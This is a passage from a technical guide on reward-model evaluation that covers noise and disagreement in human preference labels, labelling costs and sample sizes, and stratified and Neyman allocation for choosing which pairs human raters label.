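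Each swap came after the participant had chosen, and the page offered no second response for comparison, so the 91% is not a rate of wrong labels. The experiment is better evidence against the common safeguard of asking raters to justify their labels in writing, since a fluent justification does not show that the rater had a considered reason for the label. A result more directly relevant to label noise is that the participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs.

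In a separate experiment, Wu reversed some of the labels in the same dataset and trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the result. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy on the unaltered test labels by 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5 points. The average margin shrank much faster, halving when 16.3% of the labels were reversed for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger.

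Part of the shrinkage in the margin is expected under the Bradley–Terry model. If 80% of raters prefer A, the fitted margin is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Reversing a random 20% of labels leaves 68% in favour of A, and the margin falls to 0.75. The reward model still scores A higher, and the smaller margin correctly reflects less reliable labels. A more worrying result is that the smaller model changed which output it scored higher on about 20% of test pairs when 30% of labels were reversed. The disagreement rate hardly moved because many of these changes cancelled out, some towards the test label and some away from it.

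The damage also depends on which labels are wrong. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins erased nearly all of what the reward models had learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact. Human raters probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so a test with random reversals may understate the damage. With half of all labels reversed, the labels carried no information, but the model still tended to score longer responses higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39 between score and length.

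Wu also used the damaged models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. An undamaged reward model then scored the picks in place of people. Picking helped less as more labels were reversed and gave no benefit at 50%, while every damaged model's own scores kept rising with the number of responses to choose from.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who gave different ratings to nearly the same thing. They used two public datasets with scores from 0 to 100 and counted a gap of at least 15 points as inconsistent. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot responses, 136 of 683 closely matched items (19.9%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 240 of 673 (35.7%) were inconsistent.

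The PluriHarms figure overstates how often raters contradict themselves. In four of its seven pairs of prompts, one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a careful rater should have scored them differently. On the three pairs that differed only in wording, the two scores were more than 15 points apart in 29.2% of the 281 observations and more than 30 apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rephrased version.

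Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator had scored the same exchange inconsistently. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", a survey researchers' term for answers that people give without having an opinion. One annotator scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In another 14 cases, the annotator probably formed a preference on the spot from whichever consideration came to mind. One person gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model both 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the proportions don't apply to labels in general.

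The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that unstable answers make verdicts more permissive. The rating scale could also explain the pattern, because someone who scores nearly every prompt between 90 and 100 has little room to be inconsistent and will look both stricter and steadier than someone who uses the whole range. The researchers acknowledge that it is still unknown whether removing inconsistent annotators leads to better reward models.

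Picking the better of two outputs is also simpler than scoring one out of 100. A person whose scores drift by 30 points from one day to the next may still pick the same output when comparing two side by side.

### Noise or information?

Developers who treat disagreement as noise take a majority vote or drop the disputed pairs. This is clearly right where a question has one answer, and the doctoral-level raters show that much disagreement can be resolved on a second look, even on complex material. Ghafouri and colleagues give the best general defence of the practice, which is that unreliable raters and ambiguous items are familiar problems, and statisticians can give each rater and each item its own error parameter. They reply that a single noise model fails to distinguish raters who have no opinion from raters whose opinion depends on how the question is asked. They add that the contradictions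 persist among people who pass attention checks.

Coyne's point that a majority vote hides the size of the split is one reason to keep the disagreement, but there are others. Jafari and colleagues object that averaging their three psychiatrists' judgments would represent a standard of care that none of them holds. Kraus and Kroll argue that disagreement on subjective tasks may be related to raters' backgrounds. If it is, a majority vote among one group of raters will misrepresent another group.

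A developer can partly separate raters' random slips from lasting differences between raters by showing them some pairs twice. Suppose raters reverse themselves on 10% of repeated pairs and two different raters disagree on 28%. Two people with identical tastes and the same tendency to slip would disagree on about 10%, so the other 18 points come from lasting differences. The repeats should be far apart, because a rater who remembers the first answer will look more consistent than they are. Neither comparison reveals errors that all the raters share. Finding those requires other evidence, such as checked facts or slower expert review.

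### The limit that rater disagreement sets

Rater agreement also determines how low a reward model's disagreement rate can go. For a given pair, let e be the share of raters, between 0 and 0.5, who prefer the less popular output. Two raters drawn at random disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). A reward model that always scores the more popular output higher disagrees with a randomly drawn rater with probability e. No model given only the prompt and the outputs can do better, because its input doesn't identify the rater.

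Suppose rater agreement is 72%, so that 2e(1 − e) averages 0.28 over all pairs. If every pair is equally ambiguous, then 2e(1 − e) = 0.28 on each of them, which gives

e = (1 − √(1 − 2 × 0.28))/2 = (1 − √0.44)/2 ≈ 0.168.

Even the ideal reward model would disagree with a single rater on 16.8% of pairs.

Now suppose that raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. Two raters disagree half the time on the evenly split pairs, so these pairs must make up 56% of the total to produce 28% disagreement. The ideal reward model also disagrees with the human label on half of them, so its overall disagreement rate is 28%.

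Every other mixture falls between these limits. Since 1 − e is at least one half, e is never larger than 2e(1 − e), so its average cannot exceed 28%. The average is lowest when all pairs are equally ambiguous. Because 2e(1 − e) rises more and more slowly as e approaches one half, an uneven spread of ambiguity requires a higher average e to produce the same disagreement between raters.

For InstructGPT, raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which puts the floor on a reward model's measured error rate between 16.4% and 27.4%. The reward models' error rate of 27.6% was therefore between 0.2 and about 11 points above the floor, and rater agreement alone can't narrow that range. On Anthropic's dataset, researchers and raters agreed 63% of the time. If the two groups were equally reliable, the floor is between 24.5% and 37%, so Wu's estimate that 10–15% of those labels are noise looks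 too low.

Lv and colleagues treat their experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound on accuracy, and conclude that their best system, at 65.7%, had closed most of the gap. That bound holds only if experts are equally likely to pick either side of every disputed pair. The test labels are also majority votes, usually of three experts, which vary less than single labels. If all pairs were equally ambiguous, an ideal model would match a majority of three on about 92% of them, and most of the system's errors would be avoidable.

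A developer needs at least four independent labels on some pairs to find out where in the range the floor lies, and these pairs cost four times as much to label as pairs with single labels. Three labels are not enough because, with two options, the pairwise agreement rate already determines how often all three raters agree. With four raters and 72% pairwise agreement, about 12% of pairs should split two-two if all pairs are equally ambiguous, and 21% if the disagreement comes entirely from pairs on which raters choose at random. A sample of 400 pairs would usually be enough to tell these two extremes apart.

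A reward model whose error rate reaches the floor may still have learned mistakes that the raters share, as well as their preferences. If its error rate is below the floor by more than sampling error, the model probably had access to information besides the outputs, such as the rater's identity or the test labels.

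## What does a label cost, and how many are needed?

A human preference label usually costs between $0.10 and $2 from a crowd worker or trained rater, and can cost more than $40 from a medical specialist. A few hundred labels are enough to measure a disagreement rate to within five percentage points. Ranking two reward models of similar quality can take thousands of labels, unless the developer tests both models on the same pairs.

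### Documented prices

Short texts are the cheapest to label. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowd workers on Prolific labeled TikTok comments for hate speech at £9 an hour. The 5,000 labels cost $416, or 8.3 cents each. A quarter of the money went to Prolific's fee, and nearly another quarter paid for a test and a pilot before the main work.

Preference pairs take longer to label because the rater has to read a prompt and two outputs. Liu and colleagues report that their trained raters spent 10 seconds to 5 minutes on each pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over about nine months. Some researchers also labelled pairs without pay, and the estimate may not reflect their time.

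Other estimates are higher. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites a 2021 figure of $0.50 to $1.00 per example. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates $1.30 to $1.55 by dividing the cost of a 2022 crowd-work project, at least $60,000, by its 39,000 to 45,000 samples. This estimate covers only the workers' pay.

Fact-checking and review raise the price further. For *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, each of 29 professional raters compared about 40 sets of three outputs in an eight-hour day, or about 12 minutes per set. Two raters judged each prompt independently, discussed their differences and passed unresolved cases to reviewers. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) cites $25 an hour as the pay of graduate raters at a professional vendor. At that rate, one set would cost about $10 for two raters before any review,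 or $3.33 for each of its three pairs.

The cost of a specialist's label depends mostly on the hourly rate. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a medical expert charges $500 an hour and needs five minutes per label, or $41.67 a label. Advertised pay is much lower. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed median rates for medicine and nursing from $37 an hour at one company to $180 at another, so a five-minute label would cost about $3 to $15. For law, the median rates ranged from $20 to $141 an hour. Developers who hire through these companies also pay the companies' own charges.

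A machine judgement costs about a cent or less. GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 TikTok comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. Banerjee and colleagues paid one to two cents per pair to generate the conversation and get 32 verdicts from a machine judge. Their crowd label costs about 130 times as much as their cheaper machine-labelled pair, and the $41.67 specialist label about 4,000 times as much. The number of human labels a developer can save this way depends on the machine's errors.

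### Labels needed for a given margin of error

Rearranging the formula for the standard error gives the number of independent labels, n, for a chosen margin of error:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d²,

where p is the expected disagreement rate and d is the margin. At a rate of 25%, a margin of plus or minus 5 points takes 3.84 × 0.1875/0.05², or about 288 labels. A margin of 2 points takes about 1,800. The table prices these samples at Banerjee and colleagues' lower crowd estimate and at two specialist rates, assuming five minutes per label.

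| Margin of error | Labels | Crowd worker ($1.30 each) | Specialist at $180 an hour ($15 each) | Specialist at $500 an hour ($41.67 each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ± 5 points | 288 | $374 | $4,320 | $12,000 |
| ± 2 points | 1,800 | $2,340 | $27,000 | $75,000 |
| ± 1 point | 7,200 | $9,360 | $108,000 | $300,000 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels, so it costs four times as much. A margin of 5 points would have been enough to reveal the nearly nine-point gap between the Skywork model's results on two sets of Arena votes, but it is too wide to rank most of the leading reward models, which are often only two or three points apart.

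The developer has to guess p before collecting the labels. The cautious guess is 50%, which requires the most labels, 384 for a margin of 5 points and 2,401 for 2 points. Rykov and colleagues assume 50% when they report a margin of 9.8 points for a check of 100 samples. A pilot of 50 pairs usually gives a better guess and shows how many labels will be unusable. If raters call a fifth of the pairs ties and the developer drops them, getting 288 decisive labels means paying for 360.

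### When the sample contains no errors

Sometimes the question is whether a reward model ever makes a particular mistake, such as preferring an unsafe output to a safe one. Suppose it makes none in n independent pairs. If its error rate were p, the probability of such a clean result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

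If a reward model makes no errors on 100 labels, the upper bound on its error rate is 3%. With no errors on 300 labels, the bound is 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 labels with no errors, which cost $3,900 from crowd workers or $125,000 from the most expensive specialists. One error in 300 labels raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

Ordinary preference labels are too noisy for this kind of test. If raters mislabel 1% of pairs, there is a 95% chance that they will contradict a perfect reward model at least once in 300 labels. The developer therefore needs to have someone check each apparent error before counting it.

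### Two reward models on the same pairs

Suppose one reward model disagrees with 25% of labels and another with 22%, and a developer wants to measure the difference to within 3 points. If each model is tested on a separate sample of n pairs, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two sampling variances, (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.78)/n, or 0.359/n. The developer needs about 1,530 labels per model, or 3,060 in all.

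If both models judge the same pairs, each label can be used to score both models, and the pairs that both get right or both get wrong cancel out of the difference in error rates. Suppose only the first model is wrong on 8% of pairs and only the second on 5%. The variance of the difference is now (0.08 + 0.05 − 0.03²)/n, or 0.129/n, and 551 labels are enough. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the variance would be the same as for separate samples, and the only saving in labels would come from using each one twice.

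The developer can go further and label only the pairs on which the models choose different outputs. A label on any other pair counts equally for or against both models, so it can't change the difference between their error rates. Dorner and Hardt (2024) rely on the same fact in *Don't Label Twice* when they analyze binary classifiers, models that choose between two categories. In this example the models differ on 13% of pairs, so only about 72 of the 551 pairs need a label. The developer can identify those pairs from the models' scores at almost no cost. To estimate how often either model is wrong overall, the developer still needs labels on a sample of all the pairs.

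### Pairs that share a prompt or a rater

The sample sizes so far assume independent labels, but a reward model's errors on pairs from the same prompt tend to go together. If m pairs share each prompt and the average correlation between errors on two of them is ρ, the variance increases by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Ranking nine outputs for each of eight prompts gives 36 pairs per prompt, or 288 in total. If pairs from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the estimated disagreement rate is 8 times what it would be with independent pairs, so the 288 pairs are as informative as 36 independent ones. At a 25% disagreement rate, the margin of error is then 14 points instead of 5.

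The raters read only 72 outputs to produce those 288 labels, but they could have read the same number to label 36 pairs from 36 different prompts, which would be just as informative here. Ranking gives more information per output read than separate pairs only if the correlation is below 0.2.

Labels from the same rater are related too, because a rater who dislikes long answers will dislike them in pair after pair. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used real ratings to simulate comparisons between two models, with and without tracking who gave each rating. In one dataset, 123 people rated the safety of the same 350 conversations. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the simulation ignored raters' identities and 0.045 when it included them. In another dataset, where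 the same people rated all the comments in each batch of 20, including raters' identities increased the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

A developer who buys 288 labels should therefore spread them over many raters. If three people provide them all, the 5-point margin applies only to how well the reward model matches those three, and the margin for raters in general could be much wider.

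### More pairs or more raters per pair

With a fixed budget, a developer can label many pairs once or fewer pairs several times. The best choice depends on where the variance comes from. On each pair, some share of raters would contradict the reward model. That share differs from pair to pair, and its variance is the part between pairs, V₁. Raters also differ over the same pair, and the average variance of a single label around the pair's share is the part between raters, V₂. With n pairs and k raters on each, the estimated disagreement rate has a variance of

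(V₁ + V₂/k)/n.

More raters per pair reduce only the second part, while more pairs reduce both. But each new pair may also cost something to prepare, for example to write the prompt and generate the outputs. Let one label cost 1 and the preparation of a pair cost c. A budget M then pays for n = M/(c + k) pairs, and the variance becomes

(V₁ + V₂/k)(c + k)/M = (cV₁ + V₂ + kV₁ + cV₂/k)/M.

Only the last two terms in the brackets depend on k. One rises with k and the other falls, and their sum is smallest where they are equal:

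k = √(c × V₂/V₁).

Suppose V₁ is 0.05, V₂ is 0.16 and preparing a pair costs half as much as a label. The best k is √(0.5 × 0.16/0.05) = √1.6, or about 1.3. Since k must be a whole number, the choice is between one rater per pair and two. One is better, because two would cost 3% more for the same precision. Three would cost 15% more than one, and five 43% more.

A developer can calculate both parts of the variance from rates they may already know. V₂ is half the rate at which two raters disagree, and V₁ + V₂ equals p(1 − p), where p is the rate at which the reward model disagrees with a rater's label. In the example, two raters disagree on 32% of pairs, and p is 30%. If the pairs already exist and cost nothing to prepare, one rater per pair is always best. If preparing a pair costs as much as five labels, which is plausible when each output comes from a long and expensive run by an AI agent,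 the best number for the example is four raters per pair.

All this applies when the reference is a single rater drawn at random. If the developer wants to know how often the reward model contradicts the majority, one label per pair gives the wrong answer, however many pairs are labelled. On a pair where raters split 70–30, the majority of three raters favours the less popular output 22% of the time, and the majority of five does so 16% of the time. It takes 15 raters to bring this down to 5%, and closer splits need more.

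A developer who only wants to know which of two models agrees more often with the majority can go back to single labels. Dorner and Hardt prove that, with a large enough budget, one label on each of many items is more likely to identify the better classifier than a majority vote on fewer items. If each label matches the majority view 75% of the time, a vote of three matches it 84% of the time, which makes the measured gap between the models about 1.4 times as large. But the same budget covers only a third as many items, so the standard error grows by more, a factor of √3, or about 1.7. Single labels were consistently the best choice across nearly five billion numerical configurations, including those with small budgets.

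The theorem assumes that unlabelled items are cheap and that label errors don't favour the worse model. Dorner and Hardt also recommend starting with several labels per item on a small sample, to learn how ambiguous the task is. In line with the theorem, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rankings based on real ratings were consistently more stable when one rater judged each document than when two raters judged each of half as many documents.

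Several simulation studies seem to contradict this. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that, on a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make a comparison more reproducible. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) finds that 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on every dataset for at least one measure, and that the smallest sufficient budget almost always involved more than 10 raters per item.

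The difference is mostly in what they measure. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, explain that extra raters help most when testing whether a model reproduces the whole range of opinion, while extra items are generally better for testing whether it matches the majority. These simulations also represent each model by several varying responses per item, so adding responses gives a clearer picture of both the model's behaviour and the raters'. For a reward model that gives the same score every time, adding responses only gives a clearer picture of the raters.

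### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

Most of the direct evidence on label quality comes from training models, where the best mix of labels depends on the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compares the accuracy of models trained on different mixtures of good labels, assumed to cost $1 each, and weak labels, assumed to cost $0.10 each. Across five tasks with two possible answers, weak labels alone worked best with budgets up to $64, a mixture worked best between $256 and $1,024, and good labels alone worked best above $1,024.

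Banerjee and colleagues compared human and machine preference data at equal cost. Machine data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars of spending. Human data needed about $13,000 to become competitive on helpfulness and never caught up on summarisation. But a machine judge compared the trained models and may have favoured those trained on machine labels. The judge agreed with two human checkers on 66% to 78% of comparisons, while the checkers agreed with each other on 60% to 80%.

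A similar trade-off applies to measuring an error rate, because buying more labels does not correct the mistakes in them. Suppose a reward model's true error rate is 20%, specialists are always right, and crowd workers are wrong on 15% of pairs regardless of whether the reward model is. The measured rate against crowd labels will then be

0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.29,

which is 9 points too high. With $300, the developer can buy 230 crowd labels or 7 specialist labels at $41.67. The typical error, combining bias and sampling error, is about 9.5 points with the crowd and 15 points with the specialists. With $10,000, it is still 9 points with the crowd but only 2.6 with the specialists. The two options are about equally accurate at $800.

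Crowd labels are much better value for ranking two reward models. The same 15% of mistakes shrinks the measured gap between the models to 70% of its true size, so the developer needs about twice as many crowd labels as specialist labels, at one thirty-second of the price. This works only if the mistakes favour neither model. If one model scores long answers more highly, as the crowd workers do, buying more labels could make the wrong ranking look more certain.

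## Which pairs should be sent to human raters?

A developer can score a large pool of pairs with a reward model for almost nothing, but may be able to afford human labels for only 400 of them. A good default is to divide the pool into strata by margin, draw pairs at random from every stratum, and weight each stratum's result by its share of the pool. In the example below, this needs 13% to 20% fewer labels than a simple random sample to reach the same precision. The saving can reach half or more when errors are rare and mostly confined to a small part of the pool. Labelling only the doubtful pairs and averaging the results gives the wrong error rate for the pool, and adding more such labels does not correct it.

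### Why doubtful pairs alone give the wrong rate

Suppose the pool divides by margin as follows.

| Margin | Share of pairs | Disagreement rate | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 45% | 13.5 points |
| Medium | 40% | 22% | 8.8 points |
| Large | 30% | 5% | 1.5 points |

The overall disagreement rate is 23.8%. A simple random sample of 400 labels estimates it with a standard error of √(0.238 × 0.762/400), or 2.13 percentage points.

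About 120 of the 400 labels go to large-margin pairs, where the reward model and the raters nearly always agree. Moving those labels to small-margin pairs would make the estimated disagreement rate too high. If all 400 labels went to small-margin pairs, the developer would find about 180 disagreements and estimate a rate of 45%, with a 95% interval from about 40% to 50%. Buying 4,000 labels would narrow the interval, but the estimate would still be too high.

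*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the distortion can be. The study compared ten reward models two at a time. For each of the 45 match-ups, it selected from 5,000 output pairs the ten on which the two models' rescaled margins differed most. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged which output in each pair was better. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B disagreed with Claude on 75.1% of its pairs, although it had disagreed with only 22.7% of the human votes in PPE.

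The judge and the prompts may explain part of that gap, but the selection of pairs matters more. When two models prefer different outputs, exactly one of them agrees with the judge. If the two models disagree on every selected pair, the average agreement with the judge across the ten models must be 50%, however good the models are. The ten published rates average 49.9%. Luo and colleagues use such pairs to rank reward models, not to estimate their overall error rates.

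Weighting corrects the estimate as long as every stratum has some labels. Suppose the pool holds 10,000 pairs and the developer labels 157 with small margins, 174 with medium and 69 with large. The plain average will be about 28.1%, because small-margin pairs are overrepresented. Each small-margin label represents 3,000/157, or about 19, pairs in the pool, each medium-margin label about 23 and each large-margin label about 43. Weighting each disagreement by these numbers gives about 2,380 disagreements in 10,000 pairs, which is the correct rate of 23.8%.

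Weighting can't correct for a stratum that the sample leaves out entirely. A developer with labels only on small-margin pairs knows that those pairs contribute about 13.5 points to the overall error rate, but the other 70% of the pool could add between 0 and 70 points.

### Proportional allocation

Write W for a stratum's share of the pool, p for its disagreement rate and n for its number of labels, with a subscript h for the stratum. The stratified estimate is the weighted sum of the rates observed in the strata, and its variance is

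variance = Σ W_h² × p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h.

Proportional allocation gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size, here 120, 160 and 120. The variance simplifies to Σ W_h p_h(1 − p_h)/n, or 0.157/400, and the standard error falls from 2.13 to 1.98 points. This formula ignores a small reduction in variance that matters only when the labels cover a sizeable part of the pool.

Proportional allocation reduces variance by fixing in advance how many pairs come from each stratum. A simple random sample might happen to include 140 small-margin pairs and overestimate the error rate, or include 100 and underestimate it. The choice of pairs within each stratum is still random, and that accounts for most of the variance.

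A developer who has already labelled a simple random sample can get nearly the same benefit without labelling more pairs. Sorting the labelled pairs into strata by margin and weighting each stratum by its true share gives a standard error of about 1.99 points. The developer should set the boundaries between strata before looking at the labels, because boundaries chosen later could favour a convenient result.

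*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on human preference data. The researchers took three collections with complete human labels, AlpacaFarm, Chatbot Arena and HelpSteer3, hid the labels, and revealed only those for the pairs each sampling method selected. They estimated how much people preferred one designated response on average, not a reward model's errors. Two machine judges scored every pair, and the researchers divided the pairs into ten strata by score within each natural group, such as a type of task. With labels on a quarter of the pairs, sampling without these strata had a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher than proportional allocation across them. The advantage disappeared when the researchers shuffled the scores at random, which confirms that it came from the information in the scores.

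Disagreement with a reward model may be harder to predict than preference itself, so gains will probably be nearer the lower end. Using more strata does not always help. With 100 labels on HelpSteer3, splitting each of four task groups into ten strata left 30 of the 40 strata with only two labels each. Using five strata per group gave a lower error.

### Neyman allocation

Proportional allocation still spends 120 labels on large-margin pairs, where the result is nearly always the same. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, give a formula for the value of one more label in a stratum. It reduces the variance of the overall estimate by

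W_h² s_h² / (n_h(n_h + 1)),

where s_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h)) is the standard deviation of a single result in that stratum. With 120 labels in each, one more label on a small-margin pair reduces the variance about five times as much as one more on a large-margin pair. Moving labels from one stratum to another therefore pays until the next label is worth the same everywhere. That happens when the number of labels is proportional to the stratum's size times its standard deviation:

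n_h = n × W_h s_h / Σ W_h s_h.

The statistician Jerzy Neyman published this rule in 1934. In the example, W × s is 0.30 × 0.497 = 0.149 for small margins, 0.40 × 0.414 = 0.166 for medium and 0.30 × 0.218 = 0.065 for large. The medium stratum gets the most labels because it is the largest, even though its disagreement rate is lower than that of the small-margin stratum. The variance is (Σ W_h s_h)²/n, so with 400 labels the standard error is 0.380/√400, or 1.90 percentage points.

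| Design | Labels by margin (small, medium, large) | Standard error | Labels needed to match 400 random ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 120, 160, 120 | 2.13 points | 400 |
| Proportional | 120, 160, 120 | 1.98 points | 347 |
| Neyman | 157, 174, 69 | 1.90 points | 319 |

The 81 labels that Neyman allocation saves would cost about $105 at the crowd price of $1.30 each and $3,400 at the top specialist price of $41.67. Nearly two-thirds of the saving comes from dividing the pairs into strata, and the rest comes from giving the strata unequal numbers of labels. The exact split matters little, since giving each stratum a third of the labels would still produce a smaller standard error (2.01 points) than a simple random sample.

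Small-margin pairs may take raters longer, in which case they should receive fewer labels. Morikawa and colleagues note that the rule then divides each stratum's size times standard deviation by the square root of its cost per label. If small-margin pairs cost twice as much to label as other pairs, their share of the labels falls from 39% to 31%.

*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) reports that, in tests on computer vision models, stratified sampling can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Neyman allocation, which samples more heavily from strata with more variable outcomes, only sometimes improves on proportional allocation in these tests.

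Neyman allocation did help in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which estimated a language model's error rate on a benchmark from a small number of checked answers. A smaller model first answered each question ten times. The researchers grouped the questions into five strata by how much the ten answers differed in meaning, and used the small model's consistency in each stratum to guess the standard deviation there. Across four benchmarks, including one with images, the method matched the precision of random sampling with 15% to 28% fewer labels (22.9% on average). With 70 labels, it lowered the mean squared error by up to 28%.

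On MMLU-Redux, one of their benchmarks, Liu, Liu and colleagues compared several allocation rules using the same strata. Relative to random sampling, the mean squared error was 91.4% with proportional allocation, 83.7% with their approximate Neyman rule, and 82.8% with an ideal Neyman rule based on the true standard deviations. The approximate rule is deliberately cautious and adds 0.75 to every estimated standard deviation. Because the original estimates can't exceed 0.5, no stratum is sampled more than 1.67 times as densely as another. The experiment measured wrong answers to questions with known solutions, not disagreement with human preferences.

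### Why rare errors are different

Suppose the developer is measuring a rare safety error. The error rate is 0.5% on 95% of pairs and 20% on the other 5%, perhaps those about medicines or weapons, so the overall rate is 1.475%.

With 400 labels, a simple random sample would include about 20 of the risky pairs and have a standard error of 0.60 points. Proportional allocation lowers the standard error only to 0.56 points. Neyman allocation puts 92 labels on risky pairs and lowers it to 0.44 points. It would match the simple random sample's standard error with 208 labels, 48% fewer.

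The two examples differ because each step removes a different part of the variance. Proportional allocation removes the part that comes from differences between the strata's rates. Neyman allocation also removes a part equal to the size-weighted variance of the strata's standard deviations. These parts are 13% and 7% of the total variance in the example with three margins, and 12% and 35% in the example with rare errors.

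The standard deviation of a yes-or-no result changes little when the disagreement rate is moderate but falls quickly as the rate approaches zero. It is only 2.3 times as large in a stratum with 45% disagreement as in one with 5%, but 5.7 times as large at 20% as at 0.5%. Neyman allocation therefore helps little when every stratum has a substantial disagreement rate, as is usual with preference labels.

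Noisy labels can eliminate nearly all of the saving. If raters mislabel 10% of pairs, the measured error rates in the rare-error example become 10.4% and 26%, and Neyman allocation saves only about 2% of the labels instead of 48%.

### When a pilot misjudges a stratum

Neyman allocation requires each stratum's standard deviation, which the developer does not know before labelling. Yu, Zhai and Sra (2019), in *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling*, call it unrealistic to assume these are known and propose algorithms that learn them during sampling. The obvious alternative is to label a small pilot sample from each stratum, estimate the standard deviations from it and allocate the remaining labels accordingly.

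This can fail badly if the pilot finds no disagreements in a stratum. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the rule sends no more labels there. *When and How to Pilot* (2026), which concerns experiments with two treatment groups, gives the probability that all M pilot results in a group are identical:

q^M + (1 − q)^M,

where q is the true rate. For ten large-margin pairs with 5% disagreement, that is 0.95¹⁰ plus a negligible amount, or about 60%.

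With a pilot of ten pairs per stratum in the three-stratum example, the developer would therefore more often than not stop labelling large-margin pairs. The estimated error rate for that stratum would then stay at zero, and the overall estimate would be 1.5 points too low on average. The reported standard error would be about 1.6 points, lower than the 1.90 points under correct Neyman allocation. The developer would see no sign of the problem in the results, because the neglected stratum would appear to contribute no uncertainty.

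The damage is greater in the rare-error example. A pilot of 50 pairs from the safer stratum finds no errors 78% of the time. Ending sampling in that stratum after such a pilot would miss nearly a third of all errors, because the stratum is large enough to contribute 0.475 of the 1.475 points.

Morikawa and colleagues measured the effect in simulations with five strata and error rates from 2% to 35%. Two-stage allocation from a small pilot had a mean squared error 3.8 to 37.9 times that of ideal Neyman allocation. Giving every stratum the same number of labels was far safer, at 1.4 to 1.5 times. They found the same pattern with a text classifier on real online comments, split into fifths by the classifier's confidence. As the budget grew from 100 to 2,000 labels, the pilot-based method's error rose from 1.3 to 15.7 times that of ideal allocation, because more labels elsewhere could not correct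 the estimate for a stratum that the method had stopped sampling.

Their own algorithm, TS-Neyman, accounts for the uncertainty about each stratum's standard deviation. Before each new label, it randomly draws a plausible standard deviation for every stratum, given the results so far, and samples the stratum where a label would be most valuable if those draws were correct. A stratum with few labels sometimes gets a high draw, so the algorithm returns to it. On the comments, TS-Neyman stayed within about 8% of the ideal error. It works one label at a time, which may be inconvenient for a developer who sends raters batches of several hundred pairs.

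Even a pilot that finds disagreements in every stratum may be too small to be useful. In *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, Cai and Rafi (2022) found that in experiments on treatment effects, Neyman allocation based on a small pilot can be less precise than an equal split. This happens when the groups have similar standard deviations, because the allocation then mostly reflects noise in the pilot. The small and medium strata in the example have similar standard deviations, 0.50 and 0.41.

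Allocating labels by a model's confidence instead of a pilot carries a related risk. Liu, Zou and colleagues tested this method on 19 question-answering systems, where the human labels recorded whether the cited evidence supported each answer. Compared with proportional allocation, its effect on mean squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the automatic scores indicated almost certain support for the answers in the top stratum, so the rule cut that stratum from 25 labels to five, although people found support for only 77% of those answers.

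On the three preference collections, the effect of the same approach ranged from a 7% reduction in error to a 4% increase. With so little to gain, proportional allocation is the sensible default for preference labels. If a developer has good reason to expect large differences between strata, a minimum number of labels in every stratum guards against the worst failures. Another safeguard is to add one imaginary disagreement and one imaginary agreement to each stratum's pilot. For a pilot of ten with no disagreements, this gives a rate of 1/12, or 8.3%, instead of zero. The correction should affect only how many labels each stratum gets, not the final estimate.

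### A separate probability for each pair

Strata treat all small-margin pairs alike. A developer who has a prediction for every pair, perhaps from its margin, its topic and a machine judge, can give each pair its own probability of selection. Suppose the developer draws n pairs one at a time and chooses pair i with probability q_i on each draw. Let e_i be 1 if the label contradicts the reward model and 0 if it does not. With N pairs in the pool, the estimate is

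(1/n) × Σ e_i/(N q_i),

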